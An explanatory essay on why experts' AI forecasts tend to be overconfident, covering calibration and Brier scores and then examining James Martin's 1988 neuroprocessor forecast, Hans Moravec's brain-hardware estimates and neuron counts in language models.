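# Why computer experts' forecasts of AI progress tend to be overconfident

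## What does it mean to call a forecast overconfident?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Since the 1950s, people who work with computers have forecast how far and how fast the field will go. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a database of 257 such predictions, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. A timeline forecast gives the date by which AI will reach a stated ability. Other forecasts give a quantity, such as how large a certain kind of machine will be by a certain year.

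A forecast is overconfident when it expresses more certainty than the forecaster's record or evidence supports. This can be true whether the forecast predicts too much progress, too little, or the right amount. For example, someone who declares on a hunch that a machine will certainly arrive by 2030 is overconfident even if it arrives in 2029.

### Wrong, too optimistic, too sure

Suppose that in 2000 three people forecast the year in which a computer will first do some task, and that it happens in 2030. Anna's best guess is 2020, and she is 90% sure that the year will fall between 2005 and 2060. Her best guess was ten years too early, but her range included 2030, so she wasn't too sure. Ben is 90% sure that the year will fall between 2008 and 2012. He was too optimistic, which in this subject usually just means expecting things early, and he was also too sure. Clara is 90% sure of 2060 to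 2090, so she was too pessimistic and too sure.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two plausible causes of optimism: optimistic people are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both would make the published dates earlier even if every forecaster gave an honestly wide range. Readers can correct for suspected optimism by adding some years to the date, but correcting for too much certainty means widening the range at both ends.

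*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers had called overconfidence, and illustrates them with a student taking a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is too high an opinion of one's own performance, as when she thinks she got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is too high an opinion of one's performance relative to other people's, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a number, such as the length of the Nile, and a range that the person is 90% sure contains the right answer. Overprecise people give ranges that are too narrow, so the right answer falls outside them more than 10% of the time.

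Overprecision matters most in forecasts of dates. The year in which a machine first does something is an unknown number, like the length of the Nile, and a planner needs to know how far to trust the range around it. Overestimation is relevant when a researcher forecasts the success of her own project, and overplacement when she claims to forecast better than her colleagues.

The three kinds of overconfidence don't increase and decrease together, which is a good reason to treat them separately. On hard quizzes, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. A student who expected five out of ten has only a rough sense of how she did, so she reasonably keeps her estimate closer to five. If she scored one, she may guess two. She knows even less about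 how everyone else did, so her guess for them stays closer still to five, say three, and she concludes that she is below average. Overprecision is different. Changing how the question is asked can make it larger or smaller, but did not reverse it in the studies Moore and Healy reviewed.

They also warn against relying on questions with only two possible answers. If someone is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and is too sure of the answer, she has both overestimated her performance and been overprecise, and no analysis can separate the two errors. AI forecasts have a similar problem. Someone who says "90% by 2030" may have in mind a wide range of dates that is too early, or a narrow range, and asking for the range would show which.

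### Calibration

A person is calibrated if, among all the statements to which she gives a certain probability, the proportion that are true in the long run equals that probability (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, *Calibration of Probabilities*, 1976). For example, 80% of the things she calls 80% likely should happen. If only 70% do, she is overconfident, and if 95% do, she is underconfident.

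The same test works for ranges. Suppose a forecaster gives twenty ranges, each with 90% confidence, and the truth falls inside eleven of them. A calibrated forecaster would expect eighteen hits, but this one was right 55% of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the questions were independent, eleven or fewer hits would occur in about one in 17,000 sets of twenty.

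AI forecasts often break the condition that the questions be unrelated. A forecaster's ranges for twenty AI milestones may all depend on one judgement about the general pace of progress. If that judgement is off, many of the ranges miss together, and the nine misses are closer to one large mistake than to nine separate ones. The forecaster may still be overconfident, but the record is much weaker evidence of it than it would be if the questions were unrelated.

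A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

### The Brier score

To judge a set of forecasts with one number, forecasters commonly use a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised. In its usual form today, the score for one forecast is

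(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all her forecasts. Take one forecaster who says 95%, another who says 60%, and a third who shrugs and says 50%.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
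| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the event fails to happen, the forecaster who said 95% scores two and a half times as badly as the one who said 60%, a difference of about 0.54. When it does happen, the 95% forecaster scores better, but only by about 0.16. Saying 95% rather than 60% therefore gives a better average score only if events of this kind happen more than 77.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

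There is a neat way to see what overconfidence costs. If the real chance of the event is q, the average score for saying p works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is the same whatever the forecaster says. The first part is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by stating the real chance. If the real chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for saying 60%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and about 0.36 for saying 95%. The forecaster who says 95% therefore does worse than one who says 50%, even though she is right that the event is more likely than not.

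Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain. His version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures above for a yes-or-no event. He wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

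To test whether a forecaster is overconfident, we have to group her forecasts by the probability she stated and count how many in each group came true. A bad average score doesn't prove overconfidence, because a forecaster can also score badly by being underconfident or by facing harder questions.

### What a single miss can show

Testing for overconfidence requires a set of forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that if a person gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, that alone does not invalidate her judgement, since three in ten such statements ought to be false. But if she gives 0.7 to 10,000 unrelated statements and only 25 prove true, something is wrong with her probabilities. In meteorology, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research likewise advises checking a set of probability forecasts, because a single one is generally difficult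 to verify.

A single miss does carry a little information if the forecaster stated a probability. The forecaster with eleven hits in twenty misses 45% of the time, and a calibrated one misses 10% of the time, so one miss is four and a half times as likely to come from a forecaster like her. That is a reason for suspicion and well short of proof. (A miss by someone who claimed 99.9% would be a much stronger reason.)

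Even that calculation is impossible without a stated probability. In 1988 the computing author James Martin forecast that "neuroprocessors" with about 100 million artificial neurons would be common within two decades. The forecast gives a quantity and a date but no probability, so readers cannot tell whether Martin was 99% or 60% confident, and a miss at 60% would be unremarkable. One could still argue that his evidence was too weak to support such an exact claim, but that would require examining his reasons, because the miss alone does not show that they were weak.

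*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a paper built on five case studies, lists the general overconfidence of experts as one of its findings. Because the cases are few and were chosen partly for their fame, they can show how experts go wrong but not how often. The online essay *Overconfident Pessimism* originally called scientists overconfident for agreeing that the future is very hard to predict and then stating flatly that some technology is more than fifty years away. Its author later withdrew that charge in a footnote, having realised that it depended on how the same scientists' other predictions had turned out. The narrower complaint that remained was that a person cannot consistently claim to know little about the future and also rule out a technology arriving in the next fifty years.

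If overconfidence is a fixed trait, a geography quiz could help show whether a computer scientist is overconfident about AI, even if their AI forecasts can't be checked for decades. Psychologists disagree about whether it is. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, found mixed evidence that people are consistent across subjects, occasions and ways of measuring, while Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, report substantial evidence of a stable "core". Until psychologists settle this, a poor quiz score is weak evidence that someone's AI forecasts are overconfident, and the best evidence is still a long record of scored forecasts about AI.

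Contradictions between experts can also show overconfidence, even before the outcome is known. If several experts are each 90% sure of ranges that don't overlap, at most one of them can be right. Two calibrated forecasters would each miss one time in ten, so their ranges could fail to overlap on at most one question in five. If a field's experts repeatedly contradict each other this way, many of them must be overconfident, although the contradictions don't show which ones.

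AI forecasts seem well suited to this test. Armstrong and Sotala describe them as "as confident as they are diverse", and found that experts' dates were often fifty years apart. But to compare the forecasts, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. Midpoints fifty years apart contradict each other only if the ranges around them were narrow. The comparison therefore measured how much the forecasts differed, but that the forecasters were confident is only Armstrong and Sotala's impression.

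The other caution concerns who counted as an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had almost certainly misread a column of their spreadsheet, treating a record of how each person arrived at a prediction as a record of who was an expert. The error removes the support for their well-known claim that experts forecast no differently from anyone else, and it makes their finding about gaps between experts less clear. Armstrong supplied a more useful recount for Grace's correction, though he called the data very sparse. Among AI researchers, 27% of the predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% put it more than 75 years ahead. AI researchers therefore do disagree, but whether they were overconfident depends on how sure each of them claimed to be.

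### Artificial neurons, connections and parameters

People can't apply any of these tests until they agree on what would count as the forecast coming true. A number of artificial neurons is easier to check than "human-level AI", which people are likely to argue about, and this is part of the appeal of forecasts like the one from 1988.

An artificial neuron, or unit, is a simple calculator loosely modelled on a nerve cell. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and produces an output that depends on the total. A neural network is a large set of these units, usually arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Each connection between two units has its own weight. The weights are the network's main parameters, the numbers that a computer changes little by little when it trains the network on examples.

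A network with three layers of 64 units, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, has 192 units and 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 connections. (Most networks also give each unit after the first layer one extra adjustable number, which would bring the parameters to 8,320.) Doubling the width of every layer to 128 doubles the units to 384 but quadruples the connections to 32,768. A forecast stated in units therefore cannot be converted into one stated in parameters, or the reverse, without knowing how the network is wired.

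## What was forecast in 1988, and what happened?

We know Martin's forecast secondhand, from one sentence in *A.I. Gone Awry* (2006) by the computer scientist Peter Kassan. Kassan complained that a typical neural network still had no more than 64 input neurons, even though a "computer guru" had predicted in 1988 that the world would "by now" be "filled" with "neuroprocessors", each with about 100 million artificial neurons. His endnote identifies the guru as James Martin and cites the 21 November 1988 issue of *PC Week*, a trade newspaper about office computing.

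The 1988 article doesn't turn up in online searches, so Kassan's paraphrase is the only available evidence of what it said. The paraphrase's only indication of a target date is "by now". Kassan was writing in *Skeptic* magazine (volume 12, number 2) eighteen years after the forecast, and "within two decades" is that interval rounded up. But Kassan could still have said "by now" if Martin had written "by 2000". Readers also can't tell whether "filled" was Martin's idea or Kassan's.

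### The boom of 1988

Martin was writing during a revival of neural networks. Researchers had built simple ones in the 1950s and 1960s, most famously Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which learned to recognise simple patterns. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on what perceptrons could not do, and most of the money and people moved to programs built from explicit rules. Naomi Freundlich described the return of neural networks in a February 1989 feature for Popular Science, since reprinted as *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*. Memory had become cheaper and computers faster, and researchers had a better training method, backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it.

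Freundlich's main example was NetTalk, a simulated network of 300 units and over 10,000 connections that learned to pronounce English text. It babbled at first, but within a week, after training on 1,000 words, it had built up a pronouncing dictionary of 20,000. The approach was attractive because nobody had to write down the rules of English pronunciation. The physicist John Hopfield remarked in Finkbeiner (1988) that people are computationally best at "the things we can't explain at all". A network might learn such skills from examples even though programmers can't write rules for them.

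Neural networks were attracting students and investors. Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that courses at Caltech and elsewhere were turning graduate students away. In September 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning* that about 250 companies worldwide had significant neural-network projects. In the same article, the consultant Tom Schwartz forecast that sales of neural-network modelling tools would grow by 50% a year, to $150 million by 1992. Four years of growth at that rate implies sales of about $30 million in 1988. Schwartz also said that users had fewer than 12 copies of such software in June 1987 and almost 10,000 in July 1988. His forecast of several years of steady growth was therefore based on about one year of real sales.

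The *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is the most thorough assessment from the time. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, commissioned it to find out whether the excitement was justified. Over five months from October 1987, the study's panels heard some 250 presentations, including one set of 77 applications. They picked 11 of these as typical and found that four were in use. One assessed loan applications, one monitored a light-bulb production line, and one recognised a vocabulary of 100 spoken words. The fourth, a single artificial neuron that steadied voice signals on long-distance telephone lines, was perhaps the most commercially successful neural network of its day. None of the four used special neural-network hardware.

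Jasper Lupo, who sponsored the study at DARPA, personally believed that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing. But Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who directed the study and had worked on such networks since around 1960, warned that "hype and extravagant claims" were casting a dark shadow over good work. The study's panels expected neural networks to find a niche and thought them highly unlikely to replace other ways of processing information.

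According to the Los Angeles Times, DARPA's study recommended spending $400 million on the technology over eight years, which would have been one of the largest research programmes in the agency's history. A few months later, the only sum *PC Week* reported was $30 million, for a Defense Department programme to build a "neurosupercomputer".

Widrow also told the newspaper that "it might take a thousand years to build a whole brain", though he expected some useful applications within a decade. He and Martin were talking about different things, so this remark doesn't make Martin's forecast absurd. As Martin explained, a machine can have a very large number of artificial neurons without being anything like a whole brain.

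### A brain's worth of neurons by 2010

There is a scanned clipping of a PC Week column from 27 February 1989, three months after the forecast that Kassan reported. Martin is by far the most likely author, though this isn't proven. A note at the end advertises "The James Martin Productivity Series" and gives contacts for seminars.

Martin told his business readers that neurocomputers, machines containing many electronic models of neurons, were already on sale as boards for personal computers. He called them very crude compared with what engineers could build in future, and he expected them to grow because they could tolerate defects in silicon. Manufacturers print many chips on a silicon wafer and then cut it up. They would like to use the whole wafer as one enormous chip, but every wafer has some defects, and a defect can ruin an ordinary circuit. A neural network with a few dead neurons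 works almost as well as before, so Martin saw a "natural match" between neurocomputers and whole wafers. He thought similar arguments applied to neurocomputers that used light.

He also said that people could predict how many neurons would fit on a wafer in 1990, 2000 and 2010. They could be "fairly sure" that by about 2010 it would be possible to build a neurocomputer with as many neurons as the human brain. It would also run 10 million times faster.

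The forecast speed, ten million times the brain's, was partly a sensible guess. MIT Lincoln Laboratory took the brain to operate at about 100 cycles a second. Ten million times that is a billion cycles a second, or one gigahertz, which ordinary processors reached around 2000. Updating every connection in a brain-sized network at that speed is much harder. By the laboratory's figures, the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the machine would have to perform 10²³ updates a second. In the same study, the laboratory expected new hardware to reach about 10¹² within five or six years. To get from there to 10²³ by 2010, speeds would have had to double roughly every five months for sixteen years.

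Martin was much more careful about what the machine would do. He wrote that it would not be able to do what a human brain does, because "we have such a poor understanding" of what goes on inside the brain. He thought it would probably look simplistic by comparison and do simplistic things extremely fast. He expected it to be useful in telephone networks and in weapons that recognise their targets.

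Kassan's sentence about the 1988 article may have dropped qualifications like these, which is a reason to be careful with the 1988 forecast. Someone summarising the 1989 column in one sentence could easily write that Martin predicted electronic brains 10 million times faster than ours by 2010, leaving out "fairly sure" and his statement that the machine could not do a brain's work.

The two forecasts are consistent if the first was about common devices and the second about the largest machine that anyone could build. That is the natural reading, since in Kassan's version neuroprocessors fill the world, while the 1989 column describes a single neurocomputer that "we can build". The most powerful computers of any period contain a great many processors. A thousand of Martin's neuroprocessors, with 100 million neurons each, would have reached 100 billion neurons, the usual round figure for the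 brain. If both forecasts were instead about a single neuroprocessor, its size would have had to grow a thousandfold between about 2006 and 2010, which is about ten doublings, or one every five months.

### Where a figure like 100 million could come from

Neural networks in 1988 varied widely in size. Popular Science reported on two experimental chips at Bell Laboratories. One was about the size of a dime and had 54 simple processors. The other was a thin film of light-sensitive silicon on glass that could store a picture and rebuild it from a fragment. According to the magazine, it had 14,400 artificial neurons. The largest network described in the DARPA study's overview was a program with 400,000 neurons and 17 million connections. It ran on an ordinary VAX computer and filled in the outline of a tank half hidden by trees.

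| System, about 1988 | Artificial neurons | Increase needed to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone signal equaliser | 1 | 100,000,000 times |
| Bell Laboratories processor chip | 54 | 1,900,000 times |
| NetTalk (software) | 300 | 330,000 times |
| Bell Laboratories light-sensitive film | 14,400 | 6,900 times |
| Tank-outline network (software) | 400,000 | 250 times |

Both of Martin's forecasts follow from one simple extrapolation. Engineers at the time were used to the number of components on a chip doubling every eighteen months to two years, a trend known as Moore's law. If Martin started from the film with 14,400 neurons and assumed a doubling every eighteen months, he would get about 59 million neurons on one chip after eighteen years, or twelve doublings, which is close to 100 million for a forecast of this kind. By 2010 he would get about 375 million, and some 270 such chips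 together would have as many neurons as a brain.

There is no evidence that Martin did this calculation. It shows that someone could have reached his figures by a respectable method, but that the method gives little support for an exact number. Starting from the other Bell Laboratories chip gives about 220,000 neurons in 2006, 270 times fewer. The 14,400 is also doubtful. It equals 120 × 120, so the magazine may have counted the connections in a grid between 120 inputs and 120 outputs. In that case the film had far fewer neurons, and the extrapolation falls short by a factor of at least 60.

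Whole wafers were not a much better starting point. In an undated item, ST News reported that engineers had built a neurocomputer out of whole wafers and hoped to fit up to 1,000 neurons on each one soon. At 1,000 neurons per wafer, 100 million neurons would require 100,000 wafers.

Still, Martin's figure was consistent with what specialists expected. MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured networks by their number of connections and forecast that hardware would be able to hold about 10 billion connections within five or six years. That meant by about 1994, roughly twelve years before Kassan's "now". The tank-outline network had about 42 connections per neuron. At that density, a network of 100 million neurons would have about 4 billion connections, well within the forecast. At 1,000 connections per neuron, which the laboratory assumed for the brain, it would have 100 billion, ten times the forecast.

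Their forecast for speed was even bolder. They estimated that the simulators of 1988 ran at about 10 million connections a second. Reaching 10¹² in five or six years would require a 100,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every four months. They hoped to get most of this increase from new kinds of chip, several of which were still experimental.

Unlike the panels, Martin claimed that such devices would be everywhere. For that to happen, the chips had to be cheap and large numbers of people had to want them, and extrapolating neurons per chip doesn't predict price or demand. The panels had found four applications in use, none on special hardware, and forecast only a niche.

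### Neuroprocessors did not fill the world

The forecast, as Kassan reported it, failed. Neuroprocessors were not common by 2006, or even by 2008, 20 years after the forecast. Homes and offices were full of computers with conventional processors, and people who wanted a neural network generally simulated it in software.

The forecast also fails if we count any computer that could simulate 100 million neurons, which is a generous reading because "neuroprocessor" suggests a device built for the purpose. At one byte per connection, the sparsely wired network needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and the densely wired one needs 100. A typical new personal computer in 2006 had about one gigabyte, so the forecast misses only narrowly if the wiring is sparse.

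The forecast was about common devices in 2006, so one large laboratory machine would not have fulfilled it either. IBM's TrueNorth chip and Intel's Hala Point system, two well-known examples of brain-inspired hardware, don't fulfill it however many neurons they have, because both were built for research and came after 2008.

They do bear on Martin's weaker, undated claim that engineers would eventually build artificial neurons in hardware on a large scale. The 1989 forecast had a date and was about what could be built, so a single machine would have been enough to fulfil it. In 2010 nobody had a neurocomputer that had as many neurons as a brain and ran 10 million times faster.

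The 1989 column itself probably contains part of the reason. Martin explained there that computing power cost about a hundred times less on a personal computer than on a mainframe because competition among makers of personal computers was intense, and they could bring out a new design in about a year, while a new mainframe took about six. The same argument counts against specialised neural chips. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University told Popular Science that building a chip for just one network could take two or three years. In that time ordinary processors would have improved considerably, and they could run any network a researcher wanted to try. Schwartz estimated in the same article that 99% of what people called neural nets were already software simulations on conventional processors. That figure was a reason, even in 1989, to doubt that neuroprocessors would ever be common, however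 many neurons engineers could fit on them.

### Kassan's arithmetic

Kassan was right that the forecast failed, but his comparison is weak evidence for it. He compared Martin's 100 million neurons with the size of a typical network, but the size of a network doesn't show the capacity of the processor running it. A neuroprocessor with 100 million neurons could easily run a network of 64. To test the forecast, he needed to know how many neuroprocessors people owned.

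His description of the typical network is also doubtful. His endnote gives only one example, a network with 64 inputs on a NASA web page. He also wrote that most networks had "usually no more than a hundred or so" connections. That may have been true of the most common kind, since the telephone equaliser, which was in nearly every long-distance telephone system, had only one neuron. But there were also much larger networks, such as NetTalk, which had more than 10,000 connections in the 1980s.

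Kassan then tried to calculate the most connections such a network could have. He imagined three layers of 64 neurons, with every neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer and all the output neurons connected to one another. He got about 17 million. A network of this size has 8,192 connections between its layers, as the earlier example showed. Each of the 64 output neurons also sends a connection to each of the other 63, which adds 64 × 63 = 4,032. The correct total is 12,224, so Kassan's figure is about 1,400 times too high.

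The mistake probably came from confusing 64 neurons with a 64 × 64 grid of neurons. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's study used the example of a network with two layers, each a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 neurons. Connecting every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the other takes 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 connections, which rounds to Kassan's 17 million. He may have taken the number from a similar example without noticing how large the layers were.

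The error also affects his most striking claim, that the human cortex is at least 600 billion times as complex as any artificial neural network built by then. He assumed that the cortex has a thousand trillion connections and that each takes at least 10,000 numbers to describe, for a total of 10¹⁹ numbers. Dividing that by 17 million gives about 600 billion. With the correct 12,224 connections, the ratio would be about 800 trillion, so the error weakened his case.

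But a network with three layers of 64 was never the largest yet devised. The tank-outline network of 1988, which ran on a VAX, happened to have 17 million connections too, so Kassan's figures for the cortex give the same ratio of 600 billion. He offered that ratio as a minimum for every network, but any larger network built in the following eighteen years would have a lower one. Martin's forecast still fails because of the lack of neuroprocessors, whatever the size of the networks people were running.

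### What Martin got right

Martin's record looks much better outside neural networks. He studied physics at Oxford, joined IBM in the late 1950s and wrote more than a hundred books. The Independent credited one of them, *The Wired Society* (1978), with predicting the arrival of the internet. He wrote it when most Americans had never seen a personal computer. According to an article that Molloy reposted to a mailing list, Martin forecast in the book that by 2000 millions of people would use linked computers and other devices to exchange electronic mail, shop, trade shares, work at home, take classes and pay taxes. The forecast was specific enough to check, and by 2000 people were doing all of these things.

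One famous success and one well-known failure are too few to judge a forecasting record, and neither was chosen at random. Journalists remembered the first because it came true, and Kassan picked the second because it didn't. The 1989 PC Week column is a slightly fairer sample, because a reader can check everything in it. Besides the neurocomputer, it contained forecasts that the telephone equipment and computer industries would overlap a great deal by 1995, and that television, newspapers and computing would do the same by about 2005. Both look good in hindsight, although "a large amount of overlap" is a much easier target than a number of neurons. Another forecast was that every television would become a computer and every computer a television set. That was too early for most living rooms in 2005, but it has held up better than anything in the column about neurocomputers.

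## Why does a count of artificial neurons say little about when machines will gain an ability?

Martin expected engineers to match the brain's number of neurons by about 2010, but he didn't expect the result to think like a person. Other forecasters did expect human-like thinking to follow from sufficient hardware. They estimated how much computing a machine must do to match a brain, then projected the growth of computer hardware to predict the year when it would be good enough.

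Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on this argument for more than thirty years and was unusually open about how his answers changed. In the early 1970s he was trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of images, but it was far too slow. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and the field needed only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec suspected the field needed faster computers. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and concluded that the job needed about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, while the computers available to AI researchers did about a million.

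### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's later estimates, set out in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's work takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion (10⁹), instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec therefore multiplied by 100,000 and got 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second for the whole brain.

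The retina was a sensible place to start, because engineers had already written programs that did much the same job. Nobody had a program that did the job of the rest of the brain, so nobody could check whether matching a cubic centimetre of cortex takes as many computer instructions as matching a cubic centimetre of retina.

The estimate also depends heavily on whether one scales up from the retina by neuron count or by volume. In the mid-1980s Moravec used neuron count and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His 1998 figures were 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by that ratio would have given 10¹², a hundredth of the result from scaling by volume.

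Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of that estimate. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the true requirement were ten times higher, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would sound just as plausible, so the agreement does little to support his estimate.

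His forecasts of when the hardware would exist changed as follows. The last comes from his Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robots* (2008).

| When he made the forecast | Operations a second | Type of machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
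| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |
| 2008 | 10¹⁴ | A typical personal computer | 2028 to 2038 |

Much of the movement in these dates came from changing assumptions about funding. The early dates depended on someone paying for an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme or the nuclear weapons laboratories. When that began to look unlikely, Moravec asked instead when prices would fall far enough for ordinary researchers to afford the machine. Neither the size of the brain nor the trend in hardware predicts how much people will be willing to spend.

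### How an uncertain requirement becomes years

If computing power at a given price doubles every D years, the wait until it reaches the requirement is

D × log₂(R / C)

where R is the number of operations a second that the ability requires and C is the number available now. In 2008 Moravec put a personal computer at about 10¹⁰ instructions a second and the brain at 10¹⁴. The gap is a factor of 10,000, or about 13.3 doublings. At 18 months each, they take 20 years, which gives 2028.

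If the trend is exactly right but the requirement could be 1,000 times higher or lower, the predicted date could move by about ten doublings, or 15 years, in either direction. A prediction of 2028 would then become a range from 2013 to 2043. Uncertainty that large is plausible, since Moravec's own published requirements differed by a factor of 100, which shifts the date by ten years.

A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain shifts the formula's forecast by only 15 years. The formula is more sensitive to errors in the trend. If computing power doubles every 24 months instead of every 18, every wait grows by a third, and the forecast for 2028 slips to about 2035.

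All of these are dates for when the hardware will be ready. Somebody also has to write or train a program that uses the hardware well, and the formula doesn't include the time that takes. A forecaster who treats the result as the date when machines will gain the ability is assuming that the program will be ready when the hardware is.

### The hardware came, but the robots did not

Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well. In the late 1970s he expected that a supercomputer would perform a trillion operations a second in about twenty years, and by 1998 the fastest experimental supercomputers could perform a few trillion. By 2008 an ordinary desktop computer was about 10,000 times as fast as the machines robotics researchers used throughout the 1980s.

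The trend didn't accelerate as he had hoped. In 1998 he thought performance was doubling every 12 months and saw hints that the pace would increase further. At that rate, computers would have needed about 13 years from 2008 to close the remaining gap, but by 2008 he was allowing 20 or 30 years.

In the 2008 article, Moravec ranked animals by the computing power he thought it would take to imitate them: 20 billion instructions a second for a lizard, 100 billion for a mouse, 5 trillion for a monkey and 100 trillion for a person. He forecast that by 2010 human-sized robots with lizard-like minds would be able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. A few high-end desktop computers had already reached 50 billion instructions a second when he wrote, so the computing power existed two years before his deadline, but the robots did not arrive.

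His own account of the robot business suggests part of the reason. Customers wanted robots to run for at least six months without a problem, and they routinely rejected ones that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. No one can tell from a robot's computing speed how long it will run before it gets stuck.

The abilities also came in a different order than Moravec expected. He thought robots would explain themselves in conversation only once they had reached the level of a monkey, but language models were writing fluent prose by 2020, before anyone was selling a robot that could do the chores he expected of a lizard-level one.

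Moravec said it would count against his basic assumption if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after computers had enough power to match a whole brain. The robots he expected by 2010 had not appeared, which shows he was wrong to expect abilities to keep pace with hardware. Their absence doesn't count against the basic assumption, though, because affordable computers were still far short of his figure for a human brain.

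### How many neurons does a language model have?

What a group of neurons can do depends on how they are connected, which a count doesn't measure. Martin's figure of 100 million neurons is also Moravec's figure for the human retina, which detects edges and movement for the rest of the brain. A housefly has far fewer neurons, 100,000 by Moravec's estimate, but it can fly, find food and dodge a hand.

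The same point applies to the artificial neurons in language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It usually has a design called a transformer, in which each layer has two main parts. The attention part combines information from different places in the text, and the feed-forward part consists of artificial neurons. If the model represents each piece of text as a list of d numbers, a layer conventionally has 4d neurons and about 12d² parameters, of which 8d² are in the feed-forward part and 4d² are in the attention part.

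Take a model with 100 layers and d = 12,000, which is roughly the scale of GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020.

- Units: 100 × 4 × 12,000 = 4.8 million.
- Parameters: 100 × 12 × 12,000² = about 173 billion.

A model that could write fluent English had only about a twentieth of the neurons that Martin expected in a single common device, and about 36,000 parameters for each neuron. The tank-outline network of 1988 had a twelfth as many neurons as that model but only about a ten-thousandth as many connections.

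If Martin's 100 million neurons were wired like the tank-outline network, they would have about 4 billion connections. If they instead formed a 100-layer transformer, its width, d, would have to be 250,000, and it would have about 75 trillion parameters, some 18,000 times the number of connections in the first network.

For many newer models, it isn't even clear which units to count. Their designers divide the feed-forward units in each layer into groups, called experts, and the model uses only a few groups for any one piece of text. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 256 groups of 2,000 units, and uses eight groups per layer at a time. It stores about 31 million units but uses fewer than a million at once, and someone checking a forecast about neurons could defend either number.

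Training matters too. Before training, the same network has exactly as many units and parameters as it will have afterwards, and it produces gibberish.

### Brains built to a target size

Some researchers made the number of neurons their goal. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist at the ATR laboratories in Kyoto, planned to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In 1996, three years into the project, he wrote in *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* that the breakthrough was less than a year away, or at most a few years. He also wrote that reaching a billion neurons would probably require a new machine with nanoscale electronics, which didn't exist yet.

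By the end of 1998 the target had shrunk from a billion neurons to a maximum of 40 million, according to De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. They maintained that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". To fit so many neurons into the chips of the time, they had made them very simple. Each neuron added up one-bit signals from five inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. McLennan (1999), in *Building Artificial Brains*, noted that these networks did not learn. Instead, the machine generated many small circuits, kept those that did a task best and varied them over hundreds of generations.

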